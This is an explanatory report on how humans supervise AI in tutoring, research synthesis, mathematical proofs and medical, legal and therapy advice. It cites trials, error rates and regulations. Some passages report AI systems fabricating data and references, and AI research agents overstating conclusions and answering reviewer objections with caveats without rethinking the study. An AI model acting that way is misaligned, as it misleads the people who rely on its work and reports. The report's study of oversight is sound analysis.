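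Tutors clicked on the tool about once per session, a little over 2,000 times in 2,014 sessions, and some of those clicks only switched between strategies. Tutors and pupils exchanged more than 170,000 messages in the same sessions, so the AI could have written only a small share of what pupils read. The tutors may have learned from a few suggestions and applied what they learned elsewhere, as some Eedi tutors did.

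The evidence for lasting gains is thinner. Wang and colleagues had planned to use scores on a standardised test at the end of the year, but many pupils had some sessions with a tutor who had the tool and others with one who did not. The researchers therefore relied on the tests after each session, and could make only a rough estimate that a full year with the tool might raise scores by a very small amount, 0.024 standard deviations.

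Tutor CoPilot is attractive as a form of oversight because the pupil receives nothing from the AI unless the tutor acts. The tutor has usually read the pupil's mistake and started thinking about it before she asks for help, so the suggestion is less likely to anchor her than a draft that appears automatically. She can also compare three replies, rather than just accepting or rejecting a single draft.

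Wang and colleagues measured pupils' results and tutors' language, but not how often tutors rejected bad suggestions, so none of this proves that tutors catch more errors. Pupils of lower-rated tutors gained the most, but those tutors may be the least able to recognise bad advice. Because a tutor still conducts every conversation, a school cannot use this arrangement to serve many more pupils with the same staff.

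### Stanford's brief on engagement and achievement

In *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?*, Langreo (2026) summarises *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, a 2026 brief from Stanford's National Student Support Accelerator, and reports that human oversight "helps engagement, but not achievement". The underlying studies did not test the effect of checking an AI tutor's messages, although a head teacher could easily conclude from the summary that such checking does not help pupils learn.

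*Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised trials of an AI reading platform with 355 young pupils in two American school districts. Some pupils worked on the platform alone, and others had a human tutor with them. The tutors were after-school programme staff in one district and middle school students in the other. They encouraged the children, solved technical problems and talked with them about how things were going. They did not teach reading, and their job did not include checking the AI's output.

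Pupils hardly used the platform. Of those working alone, about 40% in one district and 47% in the other never opened it, despite having time set aside for it. Average use was 2.2 and 5.2 minutes a week, well below the 30 minutes its provider considers necessary for academic benefits. Having a human tutor added about one minute a week in the first district and just over four in the second. Pupils with a tutor also read 71% and 80% more stories, respectively.

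Reading scores did not improve, which is unsurprising because the tutors added only about 22 minutes of reading practice in one district and 98 in the other over the whole intervention. That is too little to show whether more time with the AI would have helped. The results also don't show whether a reviewer who corrected the AI's mistakes would have helped.

The brief, which is more carefully worded than the summary, concludes that human oversight does not "by itself" get pupils to practise enough to make gains. It also credits oversight with keeping lessons aligned with the curriculum, citing the first Eedi trial. But Eedi's platform chose the questions and LearnLM's prompt kept the model on topic, so the lessons might have stayed aligned without a supervisor.

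The Stanford researchers rate the evidence for human tutors as robust and the evidence for tutors with AI support as emerging but promising. They consider the effectiveness of AI tutors working alone unknown, and they recommend that schools prioritize tools that support tutors. This is sensible advice for a school that already has tutors. A school that can't afford any may have to choose between an AI tutor and no tutoring, and Robinson and colleagues' results suggest that it would first need an adult to get pupils to use the AI tutor.

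### What schools have to do

Oklahoma is one of 13 American states with a law on AI in education. Its Responsible Technology in Schools Act, passed in 2026, requires every school district to adopt an AI policy. According to KGOU's *'Building the airplane while it's flying'*, educators or other school staff keep oversight and final authority over any AI output. Schools may not use AI as the primary basis for high-stakes decisions such as grading, discipline, placement or whether a pupil moves up a year. They must also tell families which AI tools pupils use, and let parents opt out.

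A teacher's final authority matters more for grades than for chats. She can change a grade before it goes on the pupil's record, but once a pupil has read a wrong explanation, her authority helps him only if she finds out about it. The law, as KGOU describes it, gives her the right to overrule the AI but does not require her to review its messages the way Eedi's tutors did.

Oklahoma's state guidelines also say that pupils should use AI only under adult supervision. Several districts still let pupils use AI on school devices at home, and rely on monitoring software to detect misuse. This software might detect a pupil asking for a finished essay or writing about self-harm, but it probably wouldn't detect an AI tutor's mistake in maths.

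The Department for Education's *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools* announced that up to eight companies would test AI tutors in schools in England from summer 2026, under teacher supervision. The tools are for pupils in Years 9 and 10, and the government hopes to make successful ones available nationally from 2027. They could reach up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year.

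Chantler-Hicks (2026) noted in *DfE’s AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research* that when ministers first announced the AI tutoring plan, it was unclear how involved human teachers and tutors would be. Becky Francis, head of the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that evaluates teaching methods, said it was vital for schools to carefully monitor any use of AI tutors.

A classroom teacher couldn't supervise an AI tutor the way tutors did in the Eedi trial. If all 30 pupils in a class were chatting at the pace of the role-play, the AI would produce a message about every two and a half seconds, assuming it wrote half of the turns. A teacher who is also running the lesson can walk around, look at a few screens and answer pupils who raise their hands. That would help with the frustration that Eedi's tutors often dealt with because, unlike them, she can see pupils' faces. To catch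 factual errors, she would depend on pupils' reports, alerts or reading a sample of the chats after the lesson.

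## Who checks AI work in research, and what gets past them?

Researchers can usually check an AI assistant's work more easily than a teacher following 30 chats can, because nobody is waiting for the next message and they can compare the output with the study or interview it was based on. But the researcher who used the assistant may be the only person who makes that comparison, since editors and peer reviewers mostly see the finished paper.

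What she has to compare depends on the task. (Coding an interview means labelling its passages by theme.)

| Task | An error that is easy to miss | A check that can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding studies | The assistant leaves out a relevant study | Read some of what it rejected |
| Summarising | The summary drops an exception, such as a benefit only for the youngest children | Read the paper's results before the summary |
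| Extracting data | A real number ends up in the wrong column | Compare each value with the original table |
| Coding interviews | A label fits the words but not what the speaker meant | Read the passage in its transcript |
| Analysing | The numbers are right but do not support the conclusion | Ask someone who knows the question to examine the design |
| Writing | A reference does not exist, or does not support the sentence | Open every reference |

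### The rules for authors

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). In January 2026, the committee expanded its guidance on AI into a new section with separate parts for authors, reviewers and editors (ICMJE, 2026).

*Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a policy from the Philippine ear, nose and throat surgery journal PJOHNS, bars authors from listing an AI system as a co-author because it cannot be responsible for the work's accuracy, integrity or originality. People must make sure that all quoted material has a full citation. The policy also tells editors and reviewers not to evaluate manuscripts with AI, because doing so could breach confidentiality. A reviewer who follows that rule cannot paste a manuscript into an AI assistant to look for invented references, even if the author used an assistant to write them.

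Systematic reviews, which gather and combine all the research on a question, have more detailed rules. *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out the joint position of Cochrane, a leading publisher of medical reviews, and three similar organisations. It builds on RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis), an international set of recommendations.

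Authors remain responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI. They must show that the tool will not make the review less trustworthy. Published evaluations on similar material may be enough; otherwise, authors may need to test the tool on their own studies first. They must declare any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study is eligible or how strong the evidence is. They must also state the tool's name and version, when and why they used it, its limitations, and any interest they have in it. Help with spelling or grammar generally needs no declaration.

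Rapid reviews give up some thoroughness for speed, so their authors have more reason to rely on AI. *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews* (Gartlehner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues, 2025) tells them not to leave any step entirely to AI. It requires that a person verify all AI output and that the authors record the prompts they gave a language model. It cites research in which AI tools extracted between 4% and 31% of data incorrectly, with a median of 14%. Cochrane issued further guidance in March 2026. According to the publishing newsletter Knowledgespeak, this guidance includes categories for acceptable uses, uses that need human verification and inappropriate uses.

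These rules all rely on authors to be honest about what they did. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarises two research letters on papers submitted to medical journals. Only 3.3% to 5.7% of authors disclosed using AI, and the share who used it is probably higher. Editors therefore cannot rely on disclosures to decide which papers need a closer look.

### Finding studies

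Early in a systematic review, people read abstracts and discard the irrelevant ones. A person working alone wrongly rejects an estimated 13% of the relevant studies, according to Flemyng and colleagues. A second person would catch some of these but add a lot of work, so Flemyng and colleagues suggest AI could serve as the second reader.

*Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance* reports a test of the AI platform ISLaR on a review of pneumococcal vaccination in adults. When ISLaR judged full articles, it kept 91% of the relevant ones and 21% of the irrelevant ones. Its screening took over 90% less time than the researchers' screening.

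The irrelevant articles do little harm, because someone will read them at the next stage and drop them. The 9% that ISLaR wrongly rejected are a bigger problem, since nobody would normally look at them again.

Suppose a lone screener overlooks 13 of 100 relevant studies, and an AI tool then rereads everything she rejected. If it recognises 91% of the relevant ones, it will recover about 12 of the 13. This estimate is optimistic because ISLaR achieved that rate on full articles, which contain much more information than abstracts, and a vague abstract that misled the screener may well mislead the AI too. But recovering even half as many would be worthwhile, and the screener would only need to reread the studies the tool flagged as relevant.

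Cochrane has chosen two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, for a larger test. It will compare them with the work of two people across about 15 review updates, according to Knowledgespeak. Cochrane will decide in advance how well a tool must perform, which makes a disappointing result harder to excuse.

### Extracting data

After choosing their studies, reviewers copy details such as the number of participants and the results into a table. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of doing this during six real reviews, covering 9,341 items from 63 studies. People did all the work in one, while in the other Claude took the place of one of them and filled in the table for a person to check. The types of error and the times come from a talk about the same study, *Opportunities and Challenges for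 Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2025).

| | People only | Claude and a human checker |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect items | 11.0% | 9.0% |
| Major errors | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| Missed data | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Data in the wrong place | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Wrong calculation | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Fabricated data | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Median time per study | 125 minutes | 84 minutes |

The version with Claude was a third faster and at least as accurate. Its lead in accuracy is less certain than the published margins of error imply, because they were calculated as if all 9,341 items were independent, when the items came from only 63 studies. There was no clear difference in major errors, which could lead to wrong conclusions.

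After a person had checked Claude's work, the table still contained about 75 fabricated values. People working without AI left about 47, so humans also introduce invented data. Missing data were far more common than fabricated values in both versions, and a checker who only confirms the numbers in the table will not find the missing data.

The time saved also varied. In the review of nerve blocks for surgical pain, each study took longer with Claude (85 minutes) than without it (60 minutes). Elsewhere the savings were similar to the overall result. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) found that 13 clinical research coordinators took a median of 90 minutes to correct a spreadsheet that AI had filled in, and 150 minutes to fill in an empty one.

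The models in Gartlehner and colleagues' study, Claude 2.1 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old, and newer ones probably make fewer errors.

In *AI-driven evidence synthesis*, Claude extracted 94.8% of 1,873 items correctly, but only 78% of the items describing participants at the start of a trial. A team with little time could check the participant items twice and the rest once.

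Results for the same tool can look very different. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, found that 92% of what the AI research assistant Elicit extracted was correct, and that it found 92% of the data it should have. Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, in *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, judged that half of Elicit's entries matched the human reviewer's only partly or deviated from them. The two studies used different material and defined a match differently. A team about to use such a tool would learn more from trying it on ten of its own studies than from either percentage.

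### When two extractions agree

Gartlehner and colleagues' adjudicators decided which values were correct without knowing which method had produced them. They checked the published article when the two extractions differed, which happened for 23% of items. A mistake that appeared in both extractions would probably have gone uncounted, so the true error rates may be somewhat higher.

The same problem affects a larger project. *The American Medical Directory Panel* (2026) tested AI methods on old directories of American doctors, comparing the results with a manual transcription that typists had entered twice. The AI methods recovered between 94% and 97% of the manual entries. The paper stresses that these figures measure agreement, since nobody has yet checked a sample against the original pages. All the AI methods also worked from the same text, which software had read from the page images.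 If that software misread a smudged 3 as an 8, every method would start with the wrong number.

Two checks are therefore much more useful if they are independent. *EviStreams* (2026) describes the traditional standard for systematic reviews, in which two people extract the data without seeing each other's work and a third settles disagreements. A person who checks a table Claude filled in is not independent in this way, because she sees Claude's answers first.

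In *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults With Cancer*, a recent review, two people extracted the data separately and only then compared their results with Claude's. This saves no time, but it adds a third opinion that could not have influenced the first two. A team that mainly wants to save money will prefer to start with Claude's results, and could have a second person extract only the results that matter most to the conclusion.

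### Invented references

Language models sometimes invent references that look normal. *AI > The Promise and the Peril* recounts an example from a New York court, Mata v. Avianca (2023), in which lawyers cited six cases that an AI tool had made up, with quotations and page numbers. The airline's lawyers could not find the cases, and the judge sanctioned the lawyers who had cited them.

In court, each side has a strong reason to look up every case the other cites, while a conference reviewer has much less reason to look up every cited paper. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, note that NeurIPS, a major AI conference, tells reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line. A reviewer could follow these instructions carefully and still approve a paper with an invented reference, and adding more reviewers helps little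 if none of them looks up the references.

It is hard to count how often this happens. Court cases become known when an opponent or a judge notices a false citation, so a tally of sanctions misses the false citations that nobody looked up. The tally can also rise because judges are more suspicious, even if lawyers are no more careless than before.

A program that searched for every reference in a set of papers would find more invented ones, but it might also flag a real reference that has a misspelt title or a wrong year. It would also miss real papers that do not support the sentences citing them. This error may mislead more people, because a reader who searches for the title will find the paper and may not check anything else.

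Authors can catch invented references fairly quickly. One of the human-written papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study had 69 references, and at a minute each, an author could confirm that they all exist in little more than an hour. Confirming that each one supports the claim it is cited for takes longer, but the author should have read the sources anyway.

### Coding with several human checks

The team behind the Eedi trial had an AI model sort the tutors' 926 changes to LearnLM's drafts. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* describes the process:

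1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, compared each original draft with the edited message, taking 30 to 50 pairs at a time, and gave every change a code for its apparent purpose.
2. Two researchers reviewed the codes and refined them into a more focused set.
3. Two expert tutors read every pair of messages to check its code.
4. A researcher made a final check for consistency and accuracy.
5. The team grouped the codes into broader themes and searched the coded changes for harmful or wrong drafts.

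The third step is the most valuable because the tutors read all the pairs instead of a sample, and they knew from experience why someone might cut a question short. But they saw a proposed code before forming their own view, and the method description omits how many codes they changed. As with approval rates, a low number would not have shown how carefully they checked.

The team could have found out by asking another tutor to code 100 pairs without seeing Gemini's codes. That would also have guarded against any bias the two models share. Google built LearnLM, the model being corrected, from an earlier Gemini model, so Gemini might share its standards for good teaching and code a poor question as a good one asked at the wrong time.

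The team handled its five interviews with tutors differently. A researcher read all the transcripts before Gemini marked relevant passages and suggested labels. The researcher then defined the labels, applied them by hand to the full set and compared every excerpt with its transcript. Reading the transcripts first gives the researcher a better chance of noticing passages the model left out. This much reading and checking is manageable with five one-hour interviews but would take a great deal of time with five hundred.

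### When AI agents run the whole study

Checking is harder when an AI system also chooses the experiments and draws the conclusions. Kirgis and colleagues tested this with the research questions from two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public. They gave each question to an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out many steps by itself. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 for using the model, plus computing power for experiments.

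The papers' original authors then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission. On a scale of 1 to 6, they gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

Checking the numbers would not have revealed the main problems. The agents did all the engineering and supplied code to reproduce every result, and Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data. But one agent tested a few signals inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the original paper, called this "a huge leap". A reviewer who reran the agent's code would have got the same results and might have been reassured.

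The agents also consulted AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. But it mixed serious objections with many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats when they should have rethought the study. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient outside tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

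Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well as the AI reviewers. The result therefore doesn't show that AI reviewers can already recognise bad research.

Two papers are a small sample. The human reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar results, so the failures are less likely to be peculiar to one model.

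These reviewers had also spent months on the same questions. Ordinary peer reviewers may have only a few hours, and their decisions are much less reliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them. Peer reviewers have already accepted some AI-written work. Intology, an AI company, reported that ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi for the main proceedings, although people helped prepare the manuscript. A developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes, so one acceptance is weak evidence of the quality of the rest.

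### Mathematical proofs

In mathematics, software can do part of the checking. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten problems that researchers had made little or no progress on for at least a decade. An AI model generated the arguments, people at OpenAI helped prepare the manuscripts, and the company took responsibility for their correctness.

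OpenAI also published the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Someone who cannot yet prove a step in Lean can write "sorry" in its place. Quartz (2026) reports that the ten proofs contain no such gaps. A human reviewer would struggle to confirm that the 249-page manuscript has none.

But Lean can only check a proof against the statement someone has written in Lean. If that statement accidentally leaves out a difficult case, Lean will accept a correct proof of an easier problem. An expert still has to compare the formal statement with the original question, though this is usually much less work than checking the whole proof.

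Lean also cannot check whether a result is new. *AI and Math State of the Art* describes how OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, when it had actually found ten existing papers with solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks these problems, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". Lean could have accepted all of those proofs without revealing that they were already published.

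The software developer Simon Willison notes in *1st August 2026* (Willison, 2026) that OpenAI did not disclose how many problems it had tried without reaching a solution. The omission doesn't matter for a proof that Lean has checked, because failed attempts don't affect its validity. It matters more for a proof without a formal version, because readers need to know how often the model produces convincing but wrong arguments.

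OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts in October 2026, not all with formal proofs. If they average about 25 pages, like the August ones, they total about 18,000 pages. When a manuscript has a Lean proof, mathematicians can concentrate on whether the statement is the right one and whether the result is new, but otherwise someone has to follow the whole argument. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of research problems, that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

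## How is AI advice on health, law and personal problems supervised?

People who need advice about chest pain or a court form can't wait weeks for someone to check it, as a mathematician can with a proof. Services that offer them AI advice differ in when a human checks it and what that person has the power to do.

| Assistant | Who checks | When | What that person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caddy, which drafts answers for charity advisers | A supervisor | Before the adviser uses the answer | Edit, approve or reject it |
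| g-AMIE, which interviews patients and drafts medical advice | A doctor | Before the patient gets any advice | Edit and send the advice, or request a follow-up consultation |
| AMIE, which interviews patients and suggests diagnoses | A doctor | During the chat | Stop the chat and correct errors |
| Mo, which answers medical questions | A doctor | Within 15 minutes of each message | Hide the message and take over |
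| Therabot, a therapy chatbot | Research staff | After the message | Contact the user and correct the advice |
| Garfield.Law, which prepares debt claims | The client, with solicitors accountable | Before each step | Approve or refuse the step |

### Caddy at Citizens Advice

Citizens Advice is a network of charities that gives free advice in England and Wales. Its trainee advisers take difficult cases to a supervisor, but there are too few supervisors. A local branch in Greater Manchester built Caddy, an AI assistant, to answer advisers' questions faster and, according to SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025), to reduce the demands on supervisors.

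Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes how advisers use Caddy, an AI assistant. An adviser types a question about a client's problem. Caddy searches two approved websites, one run by the government and one by Citizens Advice, and drafts a reply with links. A supervisor edits the draft if necessary and approves or rejects it. The adviser then explains the answer to the client in her own words, so the client never deals with Caddy directly.

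Early tests of Caddy covered 1,000 calls, and 80% of the drafts needed no revision, according to the UK government's *UK's best AI engineers can apply now to build tech*. *Caddy*, a government summary of a randomised trial, reports that advisers received a checked answer in about four minutes, compared with an earlier wait that Stanford Law School gives as ten minutes. Advisers with access to Caddy were also 1.5 times as likely to resolve the client's problem and twice as likely to say they felt confident in their advice.

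The 80% is an approval rate, so it includes any wrong answers that supervisors let through, and none of these accounts says how many there were. Stanford Law School nevertheless interprets it as Caddy being right eight times out of ten. The gain in confidence is welcome only if the answers were right, since an adviser who feels sure of a wrong deadline will probably pass it on more convincingly.

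A supervisor also sees only what the adviser typed. If the adviser asks how long people have to answer a court claim but doesn't mention that this client's form arrived two weeks ago, the supervisor could approve a correct rule that misleads the client. Medguard, a government research project on prescribing, had a similar problem. Experts reviewed 277 cases. The AI detected every known prescribing issue, but it identified all the relevant issues and recommended the right actions in only 46.9% of cases. *Building better frontline services* attributes this mainly to poor reasoning about the individual patient's circumstances. The adviser knows the client's story, so she may notice that an answer doesn't fit it, which the supervisor could not do.

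The supervisor's role may be shrinking. Some advisers in the pilot asked to approve low-risk answers themselves, and the team considered allowing experienced ones to do so. It also hoped to collect vetted answers that could go out without a supervisor, perhaps through a chatbot for clients. The government's summary of the trial stated that advisers and supervisors always reviewed Caddy's output. By July 2026, when over 40 offices were using it, *Building better frontline services* described human checks "when needed". (The same page gives Caddy a 90% approval rating, but this comes from advisers and measures how much they like it.)

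Without the supervisor, the adviser is the last person to check Caddy's answer. That may be acceptable for someone with ten years' experience, but a trainee who asks Caddy because she does not know the answer may not notice when it is wrong.

### Doctors who approve the advice

Google's g-AMIE divides a medical consultation between an AI and a doctor. The AI asks about symptoms and history but isn't allowed to tell the patient what could be wrong or what to do about it. A second AI component checks each message for personal medical advice and removes any it finds. The AI then drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. A doctor reads both alongside the transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The doctor and patient don't have to be available at the same time.

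*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 60 simulated cases with actors as patients. A group of early-career doctors and a mixed group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants also interviewed the actors under the same rules. The supervising doctors did not know who had conducted each interview. They sent g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 cases. Supervising g-AMIE took a doctor about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study. Independent doctors rated the combined result higher for g-AMIE than for either human group.

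According to the independent ratings, the supervising doctors' edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases and reduced it in 13. The edits did not significantly improve the ratings of treatment plans. These results may be partly because the supervising doctors and the doctors who rated their work wanted different things from a note. Many edits only shortened the note, and some supervising doctors were thinking about billing or the patient's later care. But the raters also thought that in most cases the supervising doctors had not edited the notes appropriately.

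The supervising doctors did better with invented details, which they consistently corrected. These appeared in g-AMIE's notes about as often as the human interviewers misremembered something. The transcript was on the same screen, so the doctors could check the note against what the patient had said. A transcript is less help when the AI has failed to ask an important question. g-AMIE covered 64% of the warning signs that the examiners had listed for each case, more than either human group, though a good clinician would not be expected to ask about all of them.

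Supervising doctors also complained that they had too few ways to contact the patient or arrange more urgent care. This could be dangerous in a real service. The ban on personal advice covers referrals, so the operator would need a separate way to send someone with signs of a heart attack to hospital before a doctor opens the note.

### Doctors who follow the conversation

Google developed g-AMIE from AMIE, a system that suggests possible diagnoses to the patient during the chat. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients in Boston chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, and a doctor watched every conversation live. The doctor had to stop the chat if the patient asked to end it, or if she saw a risk of harm to the patient or others, serious distress caused by the AI, or potential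 clinical harm.

None of the seven supervising doctors had to stop a patient's chat with AMIE. They spoke to patients about a problem three times: once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's mistake about a past operation, which it had treated as upcoming.

None of the 100 chats was stopped, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3 in 100. Staff had also excluded anyone who needed emergency care, was pregnant or had a mental health complaint. Having a doctor watch each chat in full was a reasonable precaution for a first trial, but the doctor can do little else meanwhile, so a clinic short of doctors couldn't keep this up for long.

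As a second check at the clinic, doctors received the transcript and a summary before seeing the patient. In 16 of the 60 surveys these doctors completed, they reported having had no chance to read either one. If this had been the only check, nobody would have looked at AMIE's suggestions before more than a quarter of those appointments.

Mo, an assistant that the French health insurer Alan added to its medical chat in 2024, answers patients immediately. A GP must rate each message within 15 minutes, and can hide it and take over the conversation. When Mo has finished, the GP reads the whole exchange and writes to the patient to confirm or add to the advice. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024), a study that Alan funded, covers 298 conversations that patients completed with Mo over three weeks. GPs rated 45 of Mo's 1,265 messages as poor and hid three more. They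 found potentially dangerous inaccuracies in one conversation. The GPs who scored Mo were also supervising it, so these counts leave out anything they overlooked.

Fifteen minutes is a demanding limit for a doctor, but patients typically replied to Mo in about a minute, so one of them could have taken a wrong dose before the GP hid the message. The GP's closing message makes the patient more likely to hear about the mistake, though perhaps too late. This arrangement would not meet Anthropic's current requirement for review before delivery, because patients receive the advice before the GP reviews it.

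### Therabot's monitors

Reviewing a therapy chatbot's replies before they are sent is awkward, because a client who has just described a panic attack should not have to wait for someone to approve the response. Researchers at Dartmouth College therefore let their chatbot, Therabot, answer directly and monitored what it wrote. Their trial enrolled 210 adults with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder, or at high risk of one. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports 106 participants because it counts only those assigned to use Therabot, not those who waited for access.

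*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* found that symptoms improved significantly more among people with access to the chatbot, Therabot, than among those on a waiting list. The trial's staff had to intervene 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate response, such as medical advice. Clinicians contacted the participants in these cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders*.

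Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 27,000 in total, so staff intervened roughly once per 1,000 messages. MedPath's *First clinical trial shows AI therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety* reports that Nick Jacobson, one of the researchers, personally monitored all of the messages. If all the participants had started on the same day, he would have had to read nearly 1,000 of their messages a day for four weeks, plus Therabot's replies. Someone reading at that rate could easily miss a remark that was worrying only in light of the previous week's conversation, so the 28 interventions are a minimum for the number of times a participant needed a person.

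The benefits were also the combined result of Therabot and its monitors. Participants had a diagnosis or a known risk, and the staff knew how to reach them. The maker of an ordinary therapy app may have only a user's email address. Michael Heinz, the study's first author, concluded that no generative AI was ready to work in mental health care entirely on its own.

### Escalation and crisis alerts

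Few services could have someone read every message, so most use software to pick out the conversations that need a person. Alan did some of this sorting at the start. Of 1,566 conversations, Mo left 640 to human staff because they concerned insurance or administration, or showed signs of mental distress.

Sorting at the start can fail when people do not begin with their real concern. The Boston clinic excluded mental health complaints, but one patient with such a complaint still reached AMIE because the clinic had recorded a different reason for the visit.

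Companies that run consumer chatbots have far more users and know less about them. In 2025 OpenAI described two situations in which a person might read a ChatGPT conversation. If its software detected a user planning to hurt someone else, a small team read the conversation and could ban the user or report an imminent threat to the police. If the software detected a risk of self-harm in a teenager whose account was linked to a parent's, trained reviewers looked at the case and alerted the parents if they saw signs of acute distress.

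An adult who wrote to ChatGPT about suicide got the details of a crisis line. OpenAI did not report self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy. If the debt client had told ChatGPT that his family would be better off without him, he might have received the crisis line's number without anyone at OpenAI knowing. At the charity, an adviser could join the chat in response to the same message.

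OpenAI accepted that it would sometimes alert parents when there was no real danger. These false alarms take up reviewers' time, and they might also lead a teenager who was only writing a sad story to stop confiding in anyone. Even an accurate alert could make things worse if the parents are the cause of the distress.

Missed cases are harder to count, because someone would have to read a sample of the conversations that triggered no alert. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, where users are also likely to have become attached to the chatbot. Two months later, the company estimated that 0.15% of its roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed explicit signs of planning or intending suicide in a given week. At the Therabot trial's ratio of one monitor for every 106 users, this group alone would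 have required more than 11,000 monitors.

### What therapists must do

Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that restricts therapy to licensed professionals. A therapist may use AI for administration and for support such as preparing notes, but she must review its work and remains responsible for it. She needs the client's written consent to record or transcribe sessions for this purpose. AI may not conduct therapeutic conversations with clients, and it may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves the plan.

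The last rule is stricter than a duty to supervise. A commercial service built like Therabot would apparently be illegal in Illinois even if a licensed therapist read every message, because the chatbot would still be talking to the client. The law restricts general chatbots less if nobody markets them as therapy, although people also take their problems to them.

California took a different approach two months later with a law on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. Operators must have and publish a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. The law does not require a person to read the conversation. As passed, it also requires operators to report each year, from July 2027, how many crisis referrals they made. This figure will be of little use for estimating missed cases, because a high number could mean either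 that the software identifies most people in danger or that it makes a referral after every sad remark.

### Garfield.Law and the duty to supervise

Garfield.Law uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court in England and Wales. In 2025 it became the first purely AI-based law firm authorised by the SRA, which regulates solicitors there. Approval took eight months, according to the Law Gazette. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* reports that the regulator examined the product, the people and the risks, and continues to monitor the firm.

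Garfield.Law's system may not propose case law, which removes the most obvious opportunity for it to invent a citation. It takes no step without the client's approval. Named solicitors are responsible for everything it produces. The firm must carry insurance, and it had to supervise claims more closely during the launch. According to Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm*, Garfield.Law itself has ruled out advice on the merits of a case, so clients have to decide without its help whether a claim is worth bringing.

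Client approval is a real safeguard, but clients can check only what they know. Philip Young of Garfield.Law told the Law Gazette that the system prepares a letter and sends it back to the client to check. A plumber, for example, can confirm that a customer owes him £800, but he is unlikely to know whether the letter meets the court's requirements.

Solicitors could catch such mistakes if they read the letters. The SRA mentions quality-checking processes, but its announcement does not give the share of letters that a solicitor reads or the number of errors found. Their responsibility gives solicitors a strong reason to check, and the insurance may compensate a client who loses money. Neither helps the person who receives the letter in the same way. He could be the man in the debt charity's chat, who has to rely on his own adviser to notice if Garfield.Law's letter overstates what he owes.

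American lawyers have had more specific guidance since July 2024, when the American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512. The opinion is advisory, since each state makes its own rules for lawyers. It advises lawyers to understand the limits of the AI tools they use and to check the output as closely as the tool and the task require. They may not rely on AI alone for work that needs professional judgment. Managers should set clear policies on AI, and supervisors should make sure staff are trained and follow the rules.

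This does not always mean reading everything. The opinion gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many contracts. If she has already checked its summaries of a smaller set against the contracts themselves and found them accurate, she need not read the whole collection. The debt charity could test an assistant's general explanations in much the same way. Testing works less well for a client's deadline, because the right answer depends on the facts of each case.

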